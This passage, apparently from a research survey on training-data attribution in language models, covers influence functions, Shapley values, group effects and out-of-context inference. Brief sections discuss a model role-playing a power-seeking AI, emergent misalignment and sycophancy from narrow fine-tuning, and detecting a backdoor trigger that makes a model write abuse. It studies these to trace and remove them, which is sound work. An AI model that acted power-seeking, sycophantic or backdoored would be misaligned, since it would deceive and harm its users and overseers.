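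The top 500 documents may have held more than 0.25 percent of the influence. The fit covers only those 500, and influence may fall faster further down the ranking, which would raise their share. Elsewhere, Ruis and colleagues give 20 percent as an example of the share held by the top 5 percent of documents. The last rule in the table would give about 14 percent, and 1/√rank about 22 percent. Grosse and colleagues found that the top 1 percent held 12 to 52 percent, a range that lies between the first two rows and suggests more concentration.

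The fitted slopes barely change with model size. For reasoning questions that the models answered correctly, the average slope was −0.36 in both the smaller and the larger model. For factual questions, it was −0.34 in the smaller model and −0.32 in the larger, a gap smaller than the typical variation between questions.

### Whether the spread is noise

Errors in the scores can make concentrated influence look diffuse. Suppose that only 500 of 5 million documents have any real influence, each with a true score of 1, and that every measured score includes a random error, typically about 0.01 in size. The positive errors, about half of the total, would add up to roughly 20,000, compared with 500 for the real influence. The top 500 documents would then appear to hold about 2.4 percent of the positive influence instead of all of it. The ranking would still put the right documents in the top 500,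 because the errors are much too small to move any others there. Larger errors would make the ranking wrong as well.

The Cohere results show signs of such errors. For one question about a slope, the most influential document was a page about a lunar eclipse in 1946, with no apparent connection to the question. Ruis and colleagues noticed irrelevant documents in the rankings for the 35-billion-parameter model but none in those for the smaller one. If estimates get worse as models grow, influence could appear to spread out even when it doesn't.

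The scores of the two models were also almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.02 across 36 questions that both received. The highest correlation was 0.19, for a question about the capital of Belgium that both models answered in the same words. Ruis and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the larger model relies on very different documents from the smaller one.

Retraining experiments are evidence against such a complete difference. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten datasets and compared how the choice of dataset affected each size. A model with 57 million parameters generally responded much like the largest one, despite using 175 times less compute. The agreement was weaker on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two question-answering tests, particularly for the smallest models.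 These experiments changed whole datasets, so models might still differ in which individual documents they rely on. For image classifiers, though, Khaddaj and colleagues also scored individual training examples, and scores from models 1,000 times smaller predicted the largest model's behaviour nearly as well as its own scores did.

Noise can't explain everything in the Cohere study. Ruis and colleagues point out that noise should affect factual and reasoning questions alike, yet the two kinds of question produced different patterns. Noise also wouldn't keep ranking documents about slopes near the top for questions about slopes. When they removed influential documents from a fine-tuning set and retrained the smaller model, its accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number at random. This result supports the method for fine-tuning, but they couldn't run the same test on pretraining.

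Tests on other models suggest that the errors can be large. *STRIDE* (2026) compares predictions from attribution scores with the results of retraining on 256 different subsets of pretraining data. For models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, the correlation for TracIn was only 0.09 to 0.15, with no steady change as the models grew. Randomness in training would limit any method's score on such a test, though *STRIDE* reports better results for the method it introduces. Kreer and colleagues found that EK-FAC scores changed more with the chosen settings than scores from their own sampling method did.

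In one experiment on toxic language, an effect that seemed diffuse turned out to be fairly concentrated. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes how Coalson and colleagues used EK-FAC to find the training documents that made a 160-million-parameter model produce toxic text. Removing the top 10 percent of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10 percent. Removing half reduced it by a third, but also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

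The document scores mixed the influence of toxic passages with the influence of common function words and isolated odd tokens. Coalson and colleagues corrected for this and penalised only about 2 percent of tokens during training. In models with up to 1 billion parameters, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10, while fluency stayed within its normal range. Much of the influence had come from a small part of the text, which scoring whole documents had hidden. But the researchers knew what to separate from the rest because toxic language is easy to recognise, an advantage that someone tracing an unexpected inference would not have.

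### Newer models and out-of-context inferences

Even in 2023, Grosse and colleagues noted that their models were far smaller than the most advanced ones. Several later studies have applied influence methods to newer models, but not to larger ones:

- *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (2026) uses EK-FAC on models from the OLMo 2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, and 100,000 documents. Scoring every token of those documents for a single query took about 16 hours on one older graphics processor.
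- *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) covers OLMo models with up to 13 billion parameters, but it concerns how confident the models claim to be and scores only documents that a search has already retrieved.
- *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares six sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. It measures contributions to training as a whole and not to particular answers. In the middle of training, text that was hard to predict contributed a larger share, and this shift was smaller in the 12-billion-parameter model than in the mid-sized ones. Shifts between subject areas followed no single pattern across the six sizes.

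Sindlinger and colleagues saw more related grammatical structures among the influential examples as scale increased, at least for reflexives such as "himself". But they used small GPT-2 models and say it is unclear whether their results would hold for larger ones. None of this settles whether influence is more diffuse in the models people use now.

The two older studies don't test out-of-context inference either. The Cohere models wrote out their reasoning, so each step was available in the text when they produced the next one. A model that names the birthplace of Russ's spouse without writing out any steps has to combine the facts internally. The scores also left out the attention layers. Ruis and colleagues note that attention may carry out some forms of reasoning, in which case the scores could have missed documents that taught the model how to combine facts.

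Sampling is a bigger problem. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have depended on rare documents missing from the sample, which would make influence look more diffuse than it was. They think this unlikely, partly because the documents they found were clearly relevant and partly because it would be odd for a model to learn simple arithmetic from rare texts. That argument is reasonable for arithmetic, but it doesn't apply to obscure facts. Suppose a pretraining set of 2.5 trillion tokens includes the 30 documents about Russ's marriage and the 30 about Hay's birthplace. A sample of 2.5 billion tokens would contain one document in a thousand, so it would have about a 3 percent chance of including any document about the marriage, and less than a 0.1 percent chance of including at least one document for each fact.

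A ranking of training sequences by influence may not show when an ability has diffuse sources. When Grosse and colleagues looked at responses in which the assistant played a power-seeking AI, the top sequences were mostly articles about the dangers of AI, and none involved complex planning. They took this as weak evidence that the model was imitating such texts rather than planning. But they acknowledged that if the model had learned to plan from many examples, each might have had too little influence to rank near the top.

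## The case against treating documents one at a time

A ranked list gives each document one score, which is enough when documents contribute separately. But an inference that combines facts depends on which documents the model has seen together. Some researchers therefore think better approximations of the influence function will not solve the problem, because even exact scores for single documents leave out how the documents combine.

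### Three documents and one

Suppose three training documents state fact A, one states fact B, and one document is enough for the model to learn either fact. The model can draw a particular inference only if it has learned both. Removing any one of the A documents doesn't affect the inference, because the other two remain. Removing the B document prevents it, and so does removing all three A documents.

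If the inference counts as 1 when the model draws it and 0 when it doesn't, the leave-one-out effect is 1 for B's document and 0 for each A document. Ranking documents by these effects puts B's document at the top and ties the A documents with every irrelevant document in the training set.

Shapley values divide the credit differently. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in game theory in 1953 to divide what a group earns among its members. When they are applied to training data, the documents are added one at a time in a random order, and the document that completes the inference gets all the credit. A document's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. B's document completes the inference unless it comes first, which happens in a quarter of the orders, so its value is 3/4. When B's document does come first, the next document completes the inference. Each of the three A documents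 is equally likely to be next, so each has a value of 1/12.

| Documents removed | Sum of leave-one-out effects | Sum of Shapley values | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One A document | 0 | 1/12 | 0 |
| All three A documents | 0 | 1/4 | 1 |
| B's document | 1 | 3/4 | 1 |
| B's document and one A document | 1 | 5/6 | 1 |

Shapley values improve the ranking, because all four documents now score above the irrelevant ones. But they still don't describe the joint cause. An auditor who had only the scores could not tell this model from one in which the documents worked independently, with B's document adding 3/4 to the probability of the answer and each A document adding 1/12. Removing all three A documents from the training data would lower the probability by only 1/4 in the independent model, but it destroys the inference in this one.

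Computing exact Shapley values also requires training a model on every subset of the documents, which *Concept Influence* describes as too computationally demanding to be practical even for small models.

Real models respond gradually, so the example is a limiting case. Suppose each document has a 60 percent chance of teaching the model its fact. With all four documents, the model has about a 56 percent chance of learning both facts. Removing one A document lowers that chance by about 6 percentage points, and removing all three lowers it to zero. Each A document now has a visible effect and might rank well. But their separate effects add up to only about 17 points, less than a third of the 56 points lost when all three are removed together.

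### Why picking the top scores can fail

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, studied how to find the group of at most k training examples whose removal changes a chosen output the most. The usual shortcut is greedy selection, which scores each example once and takes the k highest. They tested this shortcut mainly in linear regression, where the exact effect of removing any group can be calculated.

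Part of the problem is that the individual scores are inaccurate. In linear regression, each example has a leverage h between 0 and 1, which measures how strongly the fit at that point depends on the example itself. The influence function ignores leverage, so the true effect of removing an example is the estimate divided by 1 − h. In the earlier average of ten numbers, each number had a leverage of 0.1, so the formula predicted a change of 0.9 instead of 1. Since leverage varies between examples, this error can also change their ranking.

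But Hu and colleagues proved that greedy selection can fail even when every individual effect is exact. One cause is amplification, in which a group has a larger effect than the sum of its members' effects. For c identical copies of an example, each with leverage h:

effect of removing all c copies ÷ effect of removing one copy = c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

When a document has two or more copies, removing all c of them always has more than c times the effect of removing one, because any copy that remains keeps the fit from changing much. For three copies that each have a leverage of 0.3, removing all three has 21 times the effect of removing one, which is seven times what adding up the individual effects would suggest.

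Suppose the data contains c copies of one example and c copies of another with lower leverage. Hu and colleagues proved that, for some training labels and some query, the low-leverage copies have larger individual effects but the high-leverage copies have a larger joint effect, so greedy selection picks the wrong group.

The opposite problem is cancellation. Removing the two examples with the largest individual effects can change the output less than removing only one, because once the first is gone, removing the second moves the output back toward where it started. Hu and colleagues showed that whenever the two examples interact at all, some set of labels produces this kind of failure.

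Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, describe masking, in which an example looks unimportant until others are removed. They illustrate it with five points and a fitted line. Removing the three leftmost points changes the slope more than removing any other three, and makes the line flat. But removing any one of those three alone changes the slope less than removing a particular one of the other two points. Greedy selection removes that other point first and cannot restore it, so it misses the best set. The A documents mask one another in the same way.

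An adaptive version of greedy selection refits the model after each removal and scores the remaining examples again. Hu and colleagues proved that this method solves cancellation for pairs, provided that the best pair includes the most influential single example. It also beat the ordinary version in all their experiments on real data, including one with a small neural network that classified handwritten digits. It does not solve amplification, because its first choice can be wrong. In the three-plus-one example, it would remove B's document and then stop, because no further removal would make any difference, without finding any of the A documents.

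Checking every group is rarely possible. Even at a millionth of a second per group, Konrad and Kuschnig calculate, testing every group of ten among 100 examples would take about 200 days. They found a way around this for one class of problems, in which the output of interest is a single regression coefficient. There, the effect of removing a group is a fraction. The numerator adds up what the removed examples contributed, and the denominator measures how much information about the coefficient remains. The algorithm works like this:

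1. Guess the largest value that the fraction can take.
2. Score each example by its contribution to the numerator plus the guess times its contribution to the denominator.
3. Take the k highest scores and calculate the fraction for that group.
4. Use the result as the next guess, and repeat until the group stops changing.

This method always finds the best group. In their benchmarks, it usually took three rounds and could pick 100,000 examples out of a million in less than a fifth of a second.

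Konrad and Kuschnig used the algorithm to check greedy selection on seven trials of microcredit (small loans, mostly to poor households). Greedy selection often found a group with nearly the largest possible effect, but its examples differed from those in the best group. In a trial from Mongolia, it missed a change in the best group and fell further short of the largest possible effect as the groups grew. The best groups also were not always nested, so the best group of eleven, say, might not contain the best group of ten. No ranking can produce such groups, because its top eleven always include its top ten.

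These results concern regression, and the exact algorithm does not extend to language models. But if adding up individual effects can fail in a model this simple, there is little reason to trust it in a neural network. This failure also casts doubt on the linear datamodeling score, a common way of grading attribution methods. The test adds up a method's scores within each of many subsets of the training data and checks how well the totals predict the results of retraining on those subsets. Hu and colleagues ask whether a high grade means a method is better at attribution or only that it fits the assumption that effects add up.

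### Adding a term for pairs

One remedy is to keep influence functions but correct the sum. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, start from the change in the model's parameters that removing a group would cause, which they estimate by adding up the changes for its members. The ordinary method then assumes that the loss on the query responds to this shift in a straight line. They add the curvature of the query loss, H_q:

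effect of removing the group ≈ ∇L(q)ᵀ × shift + ½ × shiftᵀ × H_q × shift

The first part is the usual sum of individual influences. The second part expands into a term for every pair of documents and a smaller correction for each individual document. A pair's term is usually positive if removing the two documents would shift the parameters in similar directions, and negative if in opposing directions.

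Suppose a model has one parameter, and removing either of two documents would raise it by 0.1. If the query loss has a slope of 1 and a curvature of 4, the ordinary estimate is that removing both documents raises the loss by 0.2. The curvature term adds ½ × 4 × 0.2², or 0.08, for a total of 0.28.

Heo and colleagues tested the method on six combinations of dataset and model. The models were a logistic regression, several small neural networks and ResNet-9, a small image classifier. For most combinations, they formed 50 groups of 400 training examples. Each group contained examples on which the model made similar predictions, because existing estimates do badly on such groups. They removed each group, retrained the model from scratch and measured the change in its average loss on test data. They then ranked the groups by estimated effect and by actual effect, and compared the two rankings.

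The ordinary sum did well on handwritten digits but had a correlation near zero on the harder combinations. TRAK and TracIn did about as well as the ordinary sum. Adding the pairwise term improved the correlation in all six cases, by as much as 0.67. This improvement is direct evidence that interactions matter, but none of the six models was a language model, and the experiments measured the effect on average test loss, not on a single answer.

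The researchers did use the method on an 8-billion-parameter language model, Llama-3.1-8B, but to select fine-tuning data. For each of seven tasks, they chose 5 percent of about 270,000 examples, using the pairwise term to penalise examples that repeated what they had already chosen. The resulting models scored an average of 66.9, compared with 63.0 for random selection and 57.3 for ordinary influence functions. On grade-school math problems, the scores were 53, 47 and 19 percent respectively. Two methods based on text similarity reached 58 percent on those problems but had lower overall averages. These results show that choosing examples by their individual scores can produce a redundant set, but they don't show that the method predicts how removing a group of examples would change a language model.

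The pairwise term also misses some interactions. It accounts for curvature in the query loss, but still assumes that each document's parameter shift can be added to the others. In the regressions that Hu and colleagues used to demonstrate amplification and cancellation, the output is linear in the parameters, so it has no curvature and the pairwise term would be zero. An earlier method by Basu and colleagues corrects the parameter shift instead, and Hu and colleagues recommend it for amplification. But Heo and colleagues found that it was unstable on their models, and adding it to their own method made little difference or made the results much worse.

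Saturation is another difficulty. If a model has learned fact A so well that the documents stating it produce almost no gradient, their estimated shifts will be close to zero, and their pairwise terms, which multiply those shifts together, will be even smaller.

### Tracing a trait instead of an answer

The second remedy traces a trait instead of a particular answer. A layer of a language model represents text as a long list of numbers, its activations, and researchers can often find a direction among them that corresponds to a trait such as flattery. *Concept Influence* replaces the gradient of the loss on one answer with the gradient of the activation along such a direction, and keeps the rest of the influence function the same. The score then estimates how much a document strengthens the trait, and depends less on the wording of a particular answer. Unlike the studies by Grosse and Ruis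 and their colleagues, this one calculated influence through the attention layers.

The main experiments concern emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples begins to behave badly in general. The researchers used four datasets, containing extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and incorrect math. Half of each dataset was harmless. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, on each dataset and had another language model score how "evil" its answers were. They then ranked the training examples, removed those at the top or the bottom of the ranking, and retrained.

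Removing the highest-ranked examples reduced the trait substantially, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training on only the top 10 to 20 percent of examples could make the model more "evil" than training on all of them. For insecure code, the score rose from about 1 percent with the full dataset to around 10 percent with the selected examples. Concept Influence also outperformed ordinary influence functions for sycophancy, although a simpler method that compares activations did best on two of the datasets.

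Neither that method nor the even simpler vector filter needs gradients. The filter measures how strongly each training example activates the chosen direction. It processed 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, while Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds and ordinary influence functions took 1,161. It worked well when the training examples resembled the behaviour, as with extreme opinions, but sometimes failed completely when they did not, as with the incorrect math. A document about arithmetic may not strongly activate an "evil" direction even if training on it makes the model more "evil". The filter is likely to miss indirect evidence for the same reason.

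The simple filter did best on a set of real conversations. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all of them raised its score on an instruction-following test from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning it on only the 5 percent of conversations that the filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score of 67, with an "evil" score of 0.8.

The researchers also grouped examples by subject using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can often interpret. They traced an answer in which the model recommended violent revenge and mentioned identity checks and privacy. Ordinary influence functions led to features for legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence led to features for criminality, conspiracy theories and historical oppression. When the researchers removed whole groups of examples in the order of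 these scores and retrained, using the Concept Influence scores again changed the trait more.

Changing the query helps when many different answers can express the same behaviour. It does not solve the three-plus-one problem, because each document is still scored separately and a group's score is the sum of its members' scores. If any one of the A documents is unnecessary when the others are present, changing the query will not reveal that.

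### Tracing a component of the model

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, trace the origins of a single component, focusing on induction heads, the parts of the attention layers that continue repeated patterns. If "Zorald Pfaff" appeared earlier in a text, an induction head makes "Pfaff" more likely the next time "Zorald" appears. They find the documents that built such a head by measuring how well it continues patterns and calculating each document's influence on that measure, using only the head's own parameters.

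They tested the method on four models from the Pythia family, with 14 million to 160 million parameters. They scored every sequence from the period of training in which the heads formed, rather than the whole pretraining set. They then repeated that part of training, either duplicating the most influential sequences, at most 10 percent of the total, or preventing the model from learning from them. Duplicating them made the heads form sooner, and leaving them out delayed or weakened the heads. Doing the same with random sequences had almost no effect.

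Many of the most influential sequences were repetitive text, such as XML, LaTeX, database entries and strings of repeated nonsense. Chen and colleagues took the 2,000 most influential sequences for the smallest model, had a language model describe their structure and write programs to generate similar text, and added the output to the training data of all four models. The synthetic text strengthened the models' induction heads by 10 to 16 percent. An auditor looking for documents with a relevant meaning would probably have passed over most of the original sequences.

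The top 10 percent of sequences accounted for up to half of the total positive influence, but models trained without the top sequences eventually developed induction heads of similar strength. The heads also grew stronger when the researchers masked a random 95 percent of the sequences during part of training. Chen and colleagues conclude that the heads come from the training data as a whole, and that the influential sequences mainly affect how quickly the heads form. A ranking can correctly identify these sequences as speeding up learning, but they are not the contributing documents in the sense used here, because removing them together does not take the ability away.

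An approach like this might help explain how a model learned to combine facts, if researchers could find the component that does so, but it would still leave out some of the training data involved. The method counts only a document's direct influence on the chosen head. Induction heads depend on other heads that keep track of the previous word, so the results can omit documents that mattered because they trained those earlier heads. Chen and colleagues also applied the method to models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, but did not retrain them to check the results.

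### The reply from those who rank documents

The most obvious objection to group methods is the amount of computation they require. The adaptive search needs a new model after every removal, and Hu and colleagues trained five neural networks each time to average out randomness. They suspect that any improvement in finding influential groups will require more computation. The pairwise term, however, adds little. Once Heo and colleagues had the gradients for Llama-3.1-8B, selecting examples with the term took only 0.07 hours of processor time per task, and the whole procedure took about 31 hours with or without it. But the term can only score groups that someone proposes or build one greedily, and they acknowledge that their greedy search is not guaranteed to find the best group.

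The number of possible groups is harder to deal with. Testing every pair of documents might be possible for a small model, but it would not be enough in the three-plus-one example, because removing any two A documents leaves the third. With the 30 documents about Russ's marriage, only removing all of them would show an effect. An auditor has to decide which documents belong together before testing them, and ranking documents by influence is one of the few practical ways to narrow down the candidates.

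Concept Influence avoids searching through groups, but it needs a concept to trace. An auditor who suspects flattery can find a direction for it, but can't do the same for a trait they haven't thought of. *Concept Influence* tries to get around this by comparing a model's internal features before and after training and tracing the new ones. It tests this on a model of 33 million parameters with a backdoor that made it write abuse when it saw a trigger. The new features were picked out without using the trigger or the abusive output, and the resulting ranking found the poisoned examples with an average precision of about 0.95.

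That result is promising, but the poisoned examples contained both the trigger and the abuse. The comparison also required a clean version of the model, which an auditor who receives only the finished model would not have.

A compromise is to use a ranking to find candidate documents, group similar ones, and retrain without each group in turn. If the three A documents used similar words, they would probably be placed in one group, and two retraining runs would show that the inference needed both that group and B's document. If they stated the fact in very different ways, they might fall into three groups, and removing any one of those would again change nothing.

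## Facts inferred from many indirect observations

The documents about City 50337 are easy to group because all of them contain that label. An auditor could remove the whole group and expect the model to stop answering "Paris". Each document's contribution is harder to determine because it depends on when the model makes the inference. The model may work out the city during training, in which case each observation shifts its weights slightly and thousands of documents contribute to the answer. Or it may store the observations and combine them only when someone asks, in which case the sources are the documents it draws on for that question, and there may be only a few.

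### Five tasks with a hidden value

*Connecting the Dots* defines the problem in general terms. Each task has a latent value z, such as the identity of a city. One procedure uses z to generate training documents, and another uses it to generate test questions of a different kind. The model can answer these questions well only if it has learned z. It must also use knowledge it already had, such as what people eat in France when it is asked to name a common food in City 50337.

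The researchers built five tasks and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on each:

| Task | Latent value | What one document shows | Documents | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | The city behind a code | A distance or a compass direction | 25,225 for five places | Named the right city 56% of the time |
| Coins | A coin's chance of landing heads | One flip | 6,000 for four coins | Usually knew which side a coin favoured, but could not tell biased coins from fair ones |
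| Functions | A rule such as x + 14 | The output for one input | 96,000 for 19 functions | Could define most of the simple functions |
| Mixture of Functions | Two functions with no names | Three inputs and outputs from one of the two | 6,000 per pair | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity Learning | Eight variables, each 0 or 1 | Whether the sum of several variables is odd or even | 32,000 | Gave the right value a probability of 80% |

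For Locations, the hidden places were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The researchers compared each with 500 known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that the model could not identify a place from a nearby town. Half of these comparisons gave a distance and half gave a direction, such as that City 50337 is north of Kinshasa. The researchers wrote each comparison in five phrasings and added a few comparisons between the hidden places, for a total of 5,045 documents per place. They added a random error of up to 200 kilometres to every distance so that the model could not match it exactly to a figure memorised in pretraining.

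Every document began with an instruction stating that a GPS company had given each city a code and that the model had access to the real names. This is a substantial hint, because the distances alone do not show that the label stands for a real city.

The researchers fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-3.5 for one pass through the data, using different codes and wordings for each copy. The models named the right city 56 percent of the time in free-form answers. They gave the right local food a probability of 57 percent when the four alternatives came from nearby countries.

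Paris is a likely guess for any unknown city, so these figures need a baseline. For free answers, the researchers measured how often the models gave each city across questions about all five codes. A model that always named one of the five cities but ignored the code would average 20 percent. For multiple-choice questions, they used the model's scores before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models beat both baselines, even when the alternatives were other cities in the same country.

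GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave to both. Because of the cost, they did not train GPT-4 on Functions. Larger models did not always do better, though. When the researchers repeated Parity Learning with the open model Llama 3, the version with 8 billion parameters stated the values more accurately than the one with 70 billion.

In the Functions task, the models could work backwards from an output to the input, although every training document gave the input first. By contrast, influence estimates for the invented president of Astrobia had dropped sharply when the name came before the description. The researchers suggest that inversion works because the functions are simple and the model can already invert them, so it does not need to learn a link between two unfamiliar names in both directions.

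Combining two learned functions was much harder. The models beat the baseline by only 6 percent when applying one function to the output of another, and by 20 percent when adding or subtracting two outputs. This was the only test for which the fine-tuning data included examples of the task, using eight other functions.

### When the documents imply one answer and the model gives another

Some failures show that the model's answer depends on more than the fine-tuning documents. When the hidden place was Ankara, GPT-3.5 tended to identify it as Istanbul, even when the data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. The researchers attribute this to the model's strong expectation, from pretraining, that an unknown city will be a famous one, and they chose five large cities to avoid the problem. An auditor who traced "Istanbul" through the fine-tuning set would find documents that point to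 Ankara, and would have to search the pretraining data for the text that made Istanbul the more likely guess.

The coin models learned that a coin was biased, but not by how much. They put the chance of heads above 90 percent for a coin that landed heads 80 percent of the time, and the researchers do not know why. Every model preferred 0.8 when asked whether a coin's bias was 0.7 or 0.8, so the models' stated answers did not reveal which bias they had been trained on. But the models trained on 0.8 gave it a higher probability than the others did, and this difference was enough to identify the training data of 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

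Other failures are harder to explain. The models defined x − 1 correctly about 65 percent of the time but showed no sign of being able to define x + 5, often answering x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead. The researchers suggest several possible causes, including the random names they gave the functions and noise between runs. An auditor reading the documents would have had no reason to expect that the models could learn x − 1 but not x + 5.

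### How many observations the answer needs

In Locations, three documents giving exact distances could be enough to identify the city. A distance of 16,960 kilometres from Sydney places City 50337 on a circle that passes through Paris. A distance of 11,650 kilometres from Santiago gives a second circle, which crosses the first at Paris and at a point in the Atlantic west of Scotland. Paris is about 6,050 kilometres from Kinshasa and the Atlantic point is about 7,300, so the distance from Kinshasa would leave only Paris.

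With an error of up to 200 kilometres, each circle becomes a band about 400 kilometres wide, and three bands may overlap in an area several hundred kilometres across. Adding more distances shrinks that area. If the errors are independent, averaging 100 distances would reduce the typical error from about 120 kilometres to about 12. A reader who assumed that the place was a famous city would need far fewer distances to identify it.

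A handful of documents is therefore enough to imply the answer. If the inference forms during training, the model used all 5,045 documents, in the sense that each one changed its weights. An auditor might still be able to remove most of them without changing the answer, but the researchers did not test how few the model needs. Even removing every distance might not change the answer, because 2,500 documents with compass directions would remain, and directions from 500 cities also narrow down a location.

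In Coins, unlike Locations, no small subset of the documents is enough to infer the fact. The researchers calculate that it takes at least 122 flips to tell a bias of 0.7 from one of 0.8 correctly 90 percent of the time. Each coin had 1,500 training documents, so a coin with a bias of 0.8 had about 1,200 that recorded heads and 300 tails. Removing one heads document lowers the share of heads from 80 percent to 79.99 percent. Removing 900 documents at random leaves it at about 80 percent, but removing 900 heads documents lowers it to 50 percent, which makes the coin look fair.

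An attribution method could correctly give every heads document a small positive score and every tails document a small negative one. But it could not identify which 900 heads documents were the sources, because the latent fact lies in the proportions of heads and tails, and any 900 of the 1,200 would support the same inference.

### Whether the model makes the inference during training

*Connecting the Dots* does not directly observe when the inference happens, since the GPT models were available only through OpenAI's interface. Its main evidence is a comparison with in-context learning, in which the model reads the examples in its prompt instead of training on them. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 up to 200 relevant examples, followed by the same test questions, and did not let it write out any reasoning. The model did no better than the baselines on Locations, Coins and Parity Learning. On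 the two tasks with functions, it beat the baselines but did worse than the fine-tuned models. Increasing the number of examples from 10 to 200 made little or no difference.

The prompts contained enough information to work out the answer. Two hundred distances and directions are more than enough to locate a city, and 200 flips are enough to tell a bias of 0.7 from 0.8 about 95 percent of the time. Since the model could not work out the answer from documents in the prompt, the researchers argue that it was unlikely to do so by recalling memorised documents while answering. They conclude that it probably learned the latent value during fine-tuning.

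The argument is indirect because reading text in a prompt differs from retrieving something from the weights. A model trained on thousands of examples might have stored rough summaries, such as that a place is very far from Sydney and north of Kinshasa. These could be easier to combine than 200 separate lines of text. The researchers also chose the tasks to show learning from fine-tuning and did not try to get the best results from prompts. With the Locations examples in the prompt, GPT-4o did better than GPT-3.5 but still not as well as a fine-tuned model.

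Work on newer models suggests that they share GPT-3.5's weakness. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues found in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) that open models often form an internal representation of a new pattern in the prompt but struggle to use it. The best closed reasoning models they tested could not use such patterns reliably either. This makes it less likely that a model could assemble a latent fact from recalled documents and use it immediately. It also means a wrong answer does not show that the model failed to find the pattern.

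The fine-tuned models could also estimate how far each hidden place was from cities missing from the fine-tuning data, typically to within 283 kilometres. No document contained those distances, so the models could not simply have recalled them, but a stored location for each place would explain the estimates.

However, the models did much worse on cities less than 2,000 kilometres away, and a model that had replaced the code with "Paris" should be able to estimate the distance from Paris to Brussels. The researchers think the models had trouble producing distances shorter than any they had seen in training. The evidence favours an inference made during training, but it doesn't rule out that the model stores part of the answer and works out the rest when asked.

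### A single vector can hold the answer

If the inference forms in training, the weights must hold something that represents the city. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, looked for it in Gemma 3 12B, an open model. They used LoRA, which trains small matrices alongside the original weights and leaves those weights unchanged. When they trained these matrices in only one layer, the matrices added a vector to the model's activations that pointed along almost the same line whatever the text, even for an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Researchers call a vector that changes a model's behaviour in this way a steering vector.

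Wang and colleagues then trained only a steering vector. For Locations and Functions, they added it only where the code name appeared in the text. With the vector, the model answered questions about the hidden value at least as well as it did with the LoRA matrices. They hypothesize that the original model already represents the concept and uses it for many purposes, so training only has to find a vector that steers the model towards it. If so, training on thousands of distances selects the model's existing concept of Tokyo or Paris rather than building a new one.

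A vector of a few thousand numbers has little room to store thousands of separate documents, so this is the best evidence that a model can answer without recalling them. It does not prove that GPT-3.5 did the same. The results for Locations were also weak. For Tokyo, the method worked only in layers 14 to 16, and only part of the time.

Training all the layers at once almost entirely failed on Locations and Functions. Wang and colleagues suspect that the additional trainable parameters let the model overfit the training examples. It might, for instance, learn to reproduce distances without learning which city they describe. Whether a model draws an inference from a given set of documents can therefore depend on which parameters the developer trains, so an attribution score is valid only for a particular way of training.

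The steering-vector account predicts many small attribution scores, because each observation moves the same vector a little. Under this account, influence functions could also connect the documents to the answer, because the distance questions and the question about the city's identity all contain the code name. Each text produces a gradient for the vector at the code name, and these gradients could align even though the texts have little else in common.

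Those scores might not carry over from one training run to another. When Wang and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds, the resulting vectors pointed in quite different directions. The vectors also differed from the obvious candidate, the model's average representation of the real name minus its representation of the code. Many vectors can apparently have the same effect, and a document that contributed to finding one may have contributed less to finding another.

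*Distributional Training Data Attribution* proposes handling this kind of randomness by estimating how the training data changes the distribution of outputs across many runs. Some examples can change that distribution greatly without changing its average. For example, training on a set of distances might lead the model to give nearly all the probability to Paris in some runs and to London in others. An average over the runs would hide this split, and a score from one run would show only one outcome.

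### True and false inferences from the same process

The steering-vector account does not explain why training would lead a model to learn a general concept instead of memorising each example. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain a related kind of inference mathematically. In their example, a model learns that several people live in Paris and speak French. When it then learns only that Raul lives in Paris, it concludes that he speaks French.

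The researchers fine-tuned five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on text about invented people. Every person had a first attribute, such as a city, but only a fifth also had a second, such as a language. The researchers then tested the models on the missing attributes and recorded where the expected answer ranked among ten candidates, with 0 as the best rank. When the pairs of cities and languages matched real life, the average rank was between 0 and 0.13. When the pairing was arbitrary, as when people from Paris spoke Japanese or players of a certain sport liked a certain kind of music, most averages were below 2.

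This suggests that the models also learned links with no basis in fact, from as few as four people per pair. But some of the evidence is weak, because several results for arbitrary pairs were close to or worse than the average of 2 that a model would get by recognising only the type of answer and guessing among the five options of that type.

To explain the pattern, Huang and colleagues analysed a transformer with one layer and one attention head. It can learn the task when its value and output matrices are trained separately, but not when a single matrix replaces them. Separate training succeeds because it favours solutions in which the product of the two matrices has a small nuclear norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and it tends to be small when a few shared patterns account for all the entries.

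A simplified case shows the effect. Suppose a table has rows for Alice and Raul and columns for "lives in Paris" and "speaks French". Training puts a 1 in three of the cells, for Alice's city, Alice's language and Raul's city. The cell for Raul's language, x, is free:

nuclear norm = √(3 + x² + 2|x − 1|)

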